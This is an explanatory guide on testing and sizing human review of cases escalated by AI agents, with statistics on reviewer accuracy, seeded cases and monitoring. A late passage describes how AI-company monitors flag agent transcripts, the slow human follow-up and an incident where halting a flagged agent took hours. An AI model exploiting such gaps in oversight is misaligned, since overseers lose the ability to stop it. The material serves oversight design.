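Ben catches more bad invoices than Ana because he is more cautious, not more skilled. Whether his caution is worthwhile depends on the costs from step 1. Ben is the better choice if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and Ana is better otherwise. The organisation could probably get either result from either person by changing the instructions it gives them. Cal has the same hit rate as Ben but is worse at telling bad invoices from good ones, so new instructions won't be enough. Cal needs training, better information or different work.

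Measuring sensitivity also helps when bad cases are scarce. Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity changes only people's cut-off, so an organisation can estimate d′ in a session with many bad cases, then measure the false alarm rate in ordinary work, where good cases are plentiful. Suppose Ana's false alarm rate falls from 10% in the session to 2% at work. If her d′ is still 2.12, her hit rate at work corresponds to a z of 2.12 − 2.05 = 0.07, or about 53%. The organisation should check this estimate against seeded cases, but it already has reason not to expect the 80% hit rate she had in the session.

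The calculation assumes that reviewers' impressions of good and bad cases are equally spread out, which may not be true. CASRA (2019), a Swiss research centre for security, reports a study of 124 airport screeners that compared d′ with other measures. One of them, d<sub>a</sub> with a slope of 0.5, assumes that impressions of bad cases are twice as spread out as those of good ones. On that assumption, Ana's expected hit rate at work would be 68% instead of 53%. (A perfect score in a small test causes a different problem, because z is infinite at 100%. A common correction adds half a case to the hits and false alarms, and one case to each total.)

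Luo and Gao use a simpler score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. It doesn't separate skill from caution as well as d′ does. Ana's score would fall from 70 points to 51 in the example above, with no change in skill. But it can be used to estimate how common bad cases are:

share of cases stopped = false alarm rate + (hit rate − false alarm rate) · p

where p is the share of escalated cases that are bad. If reviewers as good as Ana in the session stop 17% of escalated invoices, then 17% = 10% + 70% · p, and about 10% of the invoices are bad.

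### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Step 5 requires the AI's own answers to the escalated cases. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* notes that these may be unavailable. For example, each answer may cost money, or a company may refuse to give an outside auditor any answer that its system didn't use. Human answers can also be missing, as when a hospital introduces an AI and doctors stop reading the scans it doesn't escalate.

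The paper's solution is a regression discontinuity design, a method that economists and medical researchers use to evaluate policies. Suppose the invoice agent gives each invoice an uncertainty score from 0 to 100 and escalates those that score 60 or more. An invoice that scores 59.9 should be almost exactly as difficult as one that scores 60, but the agent settles the first and a person settles the second. A sudden change in accuracy at 60 is therefore probably due to the change of decision-maker:

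effect at the threshold = (accuracy just above it) − (accuracy just below it)

Analysts fit a trend to the results on each side of the threshold and measure the gap between the two trends there. If the agent's accuracy falls to 78% as scores approach 60 from below, and people's accuracy is 86% just above 60, escalation raises accuracy by about eight percentage points for invoices near the threshold.

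This works only if nothing else changes at the threshold and nobody can push a particular invoice across it. If the company also phones the supplier about every escalated invoice, the gap includes the benefit of the call. Analysts can check for an unusual cluster of cases on one side of the threshold, and for gaps at other scores where there shouldn't be any.

The estimate applies only near the threshold, so it doesn't show whether people help with the hardest invoices, those that score 90 or more. But it can help the company decide whether to move the threshold. If people do better than the agent at 60, the company might try escalating from 58, as long as the extra work doesn't make the reviewers less accurate. If they do worse, it should escalate fewer cases. The method works only when people and the AI are both settling real cases, so it suits a limited trial after shadow mode.

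### Whether test results carry over to ordinary work

People may try harder when they know someone is testing them. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on samples disguised as routine work than on declared tests. Unannounced seeded cases reduce this problem but don't remove it, because staff usually know that some of their cases are tests.

Buser and colleagues could compare how screeners did with projected pictures and with real prohibited items, because the airport also sent people through security carrying real ones. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the pictures. However, a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the pictures had almost 50% higher odds of finding a real item, which would mean finding roughly 85% instead of 79%. Scores on seeded cases can therefore help compare people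 or track changes over time, but they may overstate how many real threats people will catch.

A company can run its own covert tests by sending a few fake invoices to the address that suppliers use. This also tests whether the agent escalates the invoices, which planting cases directly in the reviewer's queue can't do.

Another objection is that planted cases look artificial, so reviewers learn to spot tests instead of threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search images from an airport's projection system. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other items, which made it easier to find. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Threats that seemed to pass through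 solid objects were not clearly easier or harder to find.

Reviewers could recognise a badly made invoice or command as a test. Analysts at Houston's forensic laboratory spotted mock cases because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, or because a fired bullet looked "too clean". One examiner correctly guessed that a case was a mock because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who identifies a mock case and explains how, and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. It uses the explanations to make later cases more realistic, but the reward also makes analysts more alert to possible tests.

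An organisation can avoid many of these flaws by adapting real cases from its own records. It should also report the results with and without the cases that reviewers recognised as tests. Excluding those cases removes correct detections that reviewers made only because they spotted a fake, but it may also remove some of the best work by the most attentive reviewers.

### Treating staff fairly

Seeded cases are a form of surveillance, and a reviewer can lose their job over a bad score. The organisation should tell reviewers in advance that it uses such cases, who will see the scores and what will happen if they score badly. It can do this without revealing which cases are tests.

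A test should also use more seeded cases to judge one reviewer than to compare groups, because one reviewer may get harder cases than another by chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a more reliable score when it has consequences for an individual. At their airport, this took about 70% more test images than a rough comparison of groups. In the European Union, screeners who score below a set threshold have to take more training, and some airports also reward or penalise people for their scores.

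A low score may not be the reviewer's fault. When the Houston laboratory found the overlooked fingerprint request, it changed its procedure. At Meta, regular tests with known answers led to more than 70 reviewer reassignments. On one product, investigations also raised the share of failed conversations that reviewers caught from 58% to 80%. Luo and Gao can't separate the effects of retraining, new guidelines and reassignment, so the figures don't show that reassignment caused the improvement.

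Reviewers should be able to challenge a score, because the reference standard may be wrong, as it was for the contaminated cocaine. If 5% of a reviewer's cases are tests, the organisation should count them towards the daily workload so that testing doesn't make the reviewer more rushed.

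## How many cases a test needs and what its result permits

To decide whether reviewers' scores are good enough, an organisation needs to know the lowest fallback accuracy at which the whole system meets its target. It also needs to know how many cases it would take to show that reviewers exceed that accuracy, and the number is often several hundred. A pass applies only to the system, staff and kind of work that the test covered.

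### Break-even accuracy

Break-even accuracy is the lowest fallback accuracy at which the whole system still meets its target. If the target is T, setting the reliability formula equal to T and solving for a_h gives

break-even accuracy = (T − c · a) / (1 − c)

Suppose the invoice agent settles 80% of invoices itself and gets 97% of those right, and the company wants 95% of all invoices handled correctly. Out of 1,000 invoices, 950 must be right. The agent gets 776 of its 800 right, so the reviewers must get 174 of the other 200 right, which is 87%.

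The agent settles four times as many invoices as the reviewers, so for each percentage point of accuracy it loses, they need four more to meet the target. If the agent is right 96% of the time, the reviewers need to be right 91% of the time. If the agent's accuracy falls below 93.75%, even perfect reviewers can't meet the target.

Reviewers can pass this test and still make the system less accurate. If they are right on 88% of the escalated invoices and the agent would have been right on 90%, overall accuracy is 95.2%, which meets the company's target but is lower than the 95.6% the agent would have reached alone.

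### How READY qualifies an agent

READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is the method that Chatrath and colleagues developed at the company Scale AI. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent on cases with known answers, and record each answer and how confident the agent was in it.
2. On half the cases, find the confidence threshold that escalates the fewest cases while the estimated reliability stays above the target plus a safety margin.
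3. Freeze that threshold.
4. Apply it to the other half and calculate a lower confidence bound for reliability, a deliberately cautious estimate that should be too high only about 5% of the time.
5. Qualify the system only if the bound reaches the target.

The second half matters because a threshold chosen for doing well on one set of cases usually does a little worse on new ones. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds qualified when the researchers included a safety margin of five percentage points, compared with 46% without it.

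The method was tested on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases in the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted whether it was right.

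No person reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues explicitly assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of them, and repeated the analysis with other values.

| Assumed fallback accuracy | GPT-5.4: cases sent to people | Sonnet 5: cases sent to people | All 16 systems, average over 31 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 76.3% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 53.0% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 38.9% |

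The gap between the two agents is 27 percentage points with the weaker reviewers and less than two with perfect ones. The gap at 90% shrank to about five points when success required both a correct answer and no serious flaws in how the agent reached it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the 39.2% and 29.6% as a measure of oversight's downside without stating the assumption behind them.

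With reviewers at 80%, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target sent every case to a person. A system can formally qualify this way without automating any cases.

READY also reports the break-even accuracy for reviewers at each frozen threshold, using the cautious bound for the machine's part. It was 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5, so a hospital whose reviewers were right 75% of the time could use Sonnet 5 but not GPT-5.4. No reviewers would have been accurate enough for GLM-5.2, because it escalated only 10.9% of cases and the evidence for its accuracy on the rest was too weak for reviewers to make up the difference.

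An organisation that has tested its reviewers can replace the assumed 90% with its own result. Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the lower confidence bound of that result, because the score may be too high by chance.

### How many escalated cases to test

Suppose the accounts staff are really right on 92% of escalated invoices, and the company wants to show that they exceed 87%. The test can go wrong in two ways. It might pass staff whose true accuracy is only 87%, and the company accepts a 5% chance of that. It might also fail staff who are at 92%, and the company accepts a 20% chance of that, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of cases is then approximately

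n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the break-even accuracy, 0.87, and p₁ is the true accuracy, 0.92. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that leave 5% and 20% in the tail. The square roots, 0.336 and 0.271, measure how much results vary from case to case. The top of the fraction is (0.5532 + 0.2283)² = 0.611. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 244.3, so the company needs 245 cases. An exact calculation, without the normal curve, gives a somewhat larger number.

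To pass, the staff have to get about 222 of the 245 cases right, or 90.6%. The pass mark is above the required 87% because staff whose true accuracy is 86% could easily score 88%. With this pass mark, staff whose true accuracy is 90%, three points above the requirement, would pass only about 39% of the time, so a failed test may mean only that there were too few cases.

The calculation treats the agent's 97% as exactly known. If that figure came from a test of 800 invoices, the true value could plausibly be 96%, and the reviewers would then need 91% instead of 87%. A company can avoid this problem by testing the whole system at once and scoring the final decision on each invoice, whoever made it. But the system's true reliability would be 96%, only one point above its 95% target, and showing that difference takes about 2,740 invoices, about 550 of them escalated. The smaller test is enough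 only if the company already has very good evidence about the agent's accuracy.

A test of this size is also too small to measure the hit rate precisely. If 10% of the escalated invoices are bad, a sample of 245 contains about 25 bad ones. A reviewer team that stops 20 of 25 has a measured hit rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 93%. The test needs a separate target for the hit rate and enough seeded cases to check whether the team meets it.

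### Allowing for differences between reviewers

The figure of 245 assumes that the results of different cases are independent. But each reviewer judges many cases, and a weak reviewer will tend to do poorly across all of them. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. It is 0 if all reviewers are equally good. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the opposite extreme, in which all patients in a medical practice are identical and there is no point in measuring more than one.

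*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, which is to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of cases per reviewer. With 25 cases each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The company then needs 245 × 3.4 = 833 cases, and 34 reviewers to judge them.

| True fallback accuracy | Cases if all reviewers are equally good | Cases if ρ is 0.1 | Reviewers, at 25 cases each |
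|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 722 | 2,455 | 99 |
| 92% | 245 | 833 | 34 |
| 95% | 85 | 289 | 12 |

A ρ of 0.1 may be too pessimistic for some teams. With an average accuracy of 92%, it implies a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points between reviewers, so a reviewer with 83% accuracy would not be unusual. If ρ were 0.02, the standard deviation would be about four points and 363 cases would be enough. The educational study reports that most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. That range is too wide for planning, so a company should estimate its own ρ from a pilot test.

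Each additional case per reviewer adds less information. With a ρ of 0.1, ten reviewers can't provide more information than 100 independent cases, even if each reviewer judges thousands. Matching 245 independent cases takes at least 25 reviewers.

Many companies don't have 25 reviewers, but they may not need that many. The correction applies when a company wants a conclusion about reviewers in general, including people it hasn't hired yet. If it only wants to know about its ten current reviewers, and they will share the work as evenly as they shared the test, about 245 cases are enough, but the result doesn't apply to anyone else.

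Cases can be clustered too, if several reviewers judge the same invoice or many invoices come from one supplier. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 clinicians assessed 25 patients each. The 800 assessments covered only 192 different patients, so the analysis allowed for differences between patients as well as between clinicians. Software for comparing AI models, such as *evalci* (2026), already corrects for clustering and calculates sample sizes, and the same statistics apply to people.

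### What no misses in 300 cases means

For rare but severe errors, such as paying a large invoice to a fraudster, a company may hope to see no misses, but a perfect score wouldn't show that the miss rate is zero. If reviewers miss a share q of dangerous cases, their chance of catching all n seeded ones is (1 − q)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A perfect score on 300 cases would therefore be surprising if the miss rate were above 1%, but it wouldn't rule out a lower rate.

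Under the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit for the miss rate is about 3/n after no misses in n cases. Medical researchers use it to estimate an upper limit on the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no harm doesn't prove a treatment is harmless. The forensic laboratory in Houston had no unsatisfactory results in 901 mock cases, which is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%.

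The limit rises quickly if the cases are less informative than they look:

- A single miss in 300 raises it from 1% to about 1.6%.
- If the 300 cases cover six kinds of fraud, with 50 of each, the limit for any one kind is 6%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule applies to subgroups in this way.
- If 12 reviewers judged 25 cases each and ρ is 0.1, the 300 cases are worth about 88 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 3.4%.

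Whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable depends on how often dangerous cases arrive. At ten a week, it would mean about five misses a year. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 seeded cases without a miss, which few organisations could manage. For errors severe enough to require that rate, a hard limit, such as a cap on what the agent can pay, is more realistic than a better test.

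### Changes that void a result

A pass is evidence only about the arrangement that was tested, and ordinary changes can make it irrelevant. A new model makes different mistakes and escalates different cases. A new escalation threshold makes the reviewers' cases easier or harder. New staff may be less accurate than the people who passed, and higher volume leaves less time for each case. The mix of cases can also change without any decision by the company, for instance when fraudsters invent a new trick.

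Small changes to a model's set-up can greatly change how many cases go to human review. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) set up OpenAI's model GPT-4o in eight reasonable ways to sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament by topic. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that flagged every answer with a score below 0.99 for review would have flagged 0.9% of answers in one set-up and 41.0% in another. In the set-up with the fewest flags, the model reasoned before answering, and the procedure may have recorded the score before the model reached its final answer. A company could easily introduce this flaw by editing a prompt, and would not be able to detect it from its accuracy figures.

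Chatrath and colleagues recalculate from the saved records if only the target, the costs or the assumption about reviewers changes. If the definition of a correct answer changes, they score the saved records again, provided those contain enough detail. They run the agent again if the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes. Recalculating makes sense for reviewers whose accuracy was only assumed. Once a company has measured its reviewers, it needs to measure them again if their staffing or workload changes.

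### Monitoring after deployment

READY leaves the design of monitoring to others, but each of these changes leaves traces that a company can look for.

| Change | What would detect it |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | A version log; a fixed set of old cases that the company reruns every week |
| New threshold | A log of settings; the daily number of escalations |
| New staff | Seeded-case results for each newcomer |
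| Higher volume | Queue length, time per case, and the hit rate late in a shift |
| Changed case mix | The types of case escalated; a regular audit of a random sample |

The weekly rerun matters most when a supplier can update a model without notice. In Yorke's study, two runs with identical settings disagreed on 2.8% of answers on average, so only a clearly larger difference should cause concern. The number of escalations also varies by chance. If a company handles 1,000 invoices a week and normally escalates 20%, the weekly total will usually fall between 175 and 225.

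Seeded cases measure reviewers directly but slowly. By the sample-size formula above, a company would need about 69 seeded bad invoices to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80%. At five a week, that takes 14 weeks, so faster but less direct signs are also useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong. If 10% of an agent's proposals are wrong and the reviewer rejects 1% of all proposals, the reviewer is catching at most a tenth of the errors.

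The first sign of a surge in volume is delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines the people who check on AI agents inside AI companies. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after AI filters the rest out. At that pace, they would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident, though they could presumably speed up in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues propose tracking the time from an agent's action to an effective response, not just to the first review. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

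They also propose that companies report the share of seeded flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers behind them. Outside testers have done this for some of the monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the reviewers.

Luo and Gao at Meta treat a drop in quality as a reason to investigate both the human raters and the AI judge, without assuming which caused it. Jarmak recommends targeted checks after every relevant change to the system, which takes fewer resources than waiting for routine monitoring to reveal a problem.

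### What to do when reviewers fail

First, the company should check whether the result shows that reviewers are below the break-even accuracy or only fails to show that they are above it. If the result is inconclusive, testing more cases may settle the question, provided the company decides on the larger number in advance. It should not repeat the test until reviewers pass, because reviewers whose true accuracy is exactly 87% have a 5% chance of passing one test but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. For the same reason, READY requires new cases after any change to the escalation rule.

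Suppose the reviewers' true reliability is 82%. The whole system's reliability is then 94%, one percentage point below the target. The company has four main options.

Retraining suits reviewers who lack knowledge, but someone has to check their work in the meantime, and they need a new test afterwards. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets out this sequence for people who examine Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer. Anyone who scores below 90% on ten slides must take another test within 45 days. If they fail again, the laboratory has to train them and have their later slides re-examined until they pass a test of 20 slides. The sequence is sensible, but ten slides are very few. If every slide counts equally, someone who is right 80% of the time has a 38% chance of passing, and someone who is right 95% of the time has a 9% chance of failing.

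**The company can add a second reviewer.** Two people judge each invoice separately, and a third settles disagreements. If their errors are unrelated, fallback accuracy rises from 82% to 91%, well above break-even, and each invoice needs about 2.3 readings on average. But if every reviewer misjudges the same one invoice in ten, accuracy rises only to 88%. The company therefore has to test this arrangement with real pairs of reviewers.

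**The company can narrow the system's use.** Reviewers who are right on 82% of escalated cases overall may still handle one kind of case badly. Suppose 50 of the 200 escalated invoices involve a change of bank details, and the reviewers are right on 55% of those and 91% of the others. If the company takes those 50 out of the system and gives them to a specialist, the reliability on the remaining 950 is 96%. The specialist's accuracy needs testing too. The company should also confirm the 91% on new cases, because choosing which group to remove after seeing the results inflates the score for the rest.

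**The system can stop safely** by leaving a doubtful invoice unpaid until the supplier confirms it by a separate route. This works where waiting does little harm, and it doesn't depend on a tired reviewer's judgement. The company should count the unpaid invoices separately, because suppliers will still expect payment and a system that leaves its hardest cases unsettled will seem more reliable than it is.
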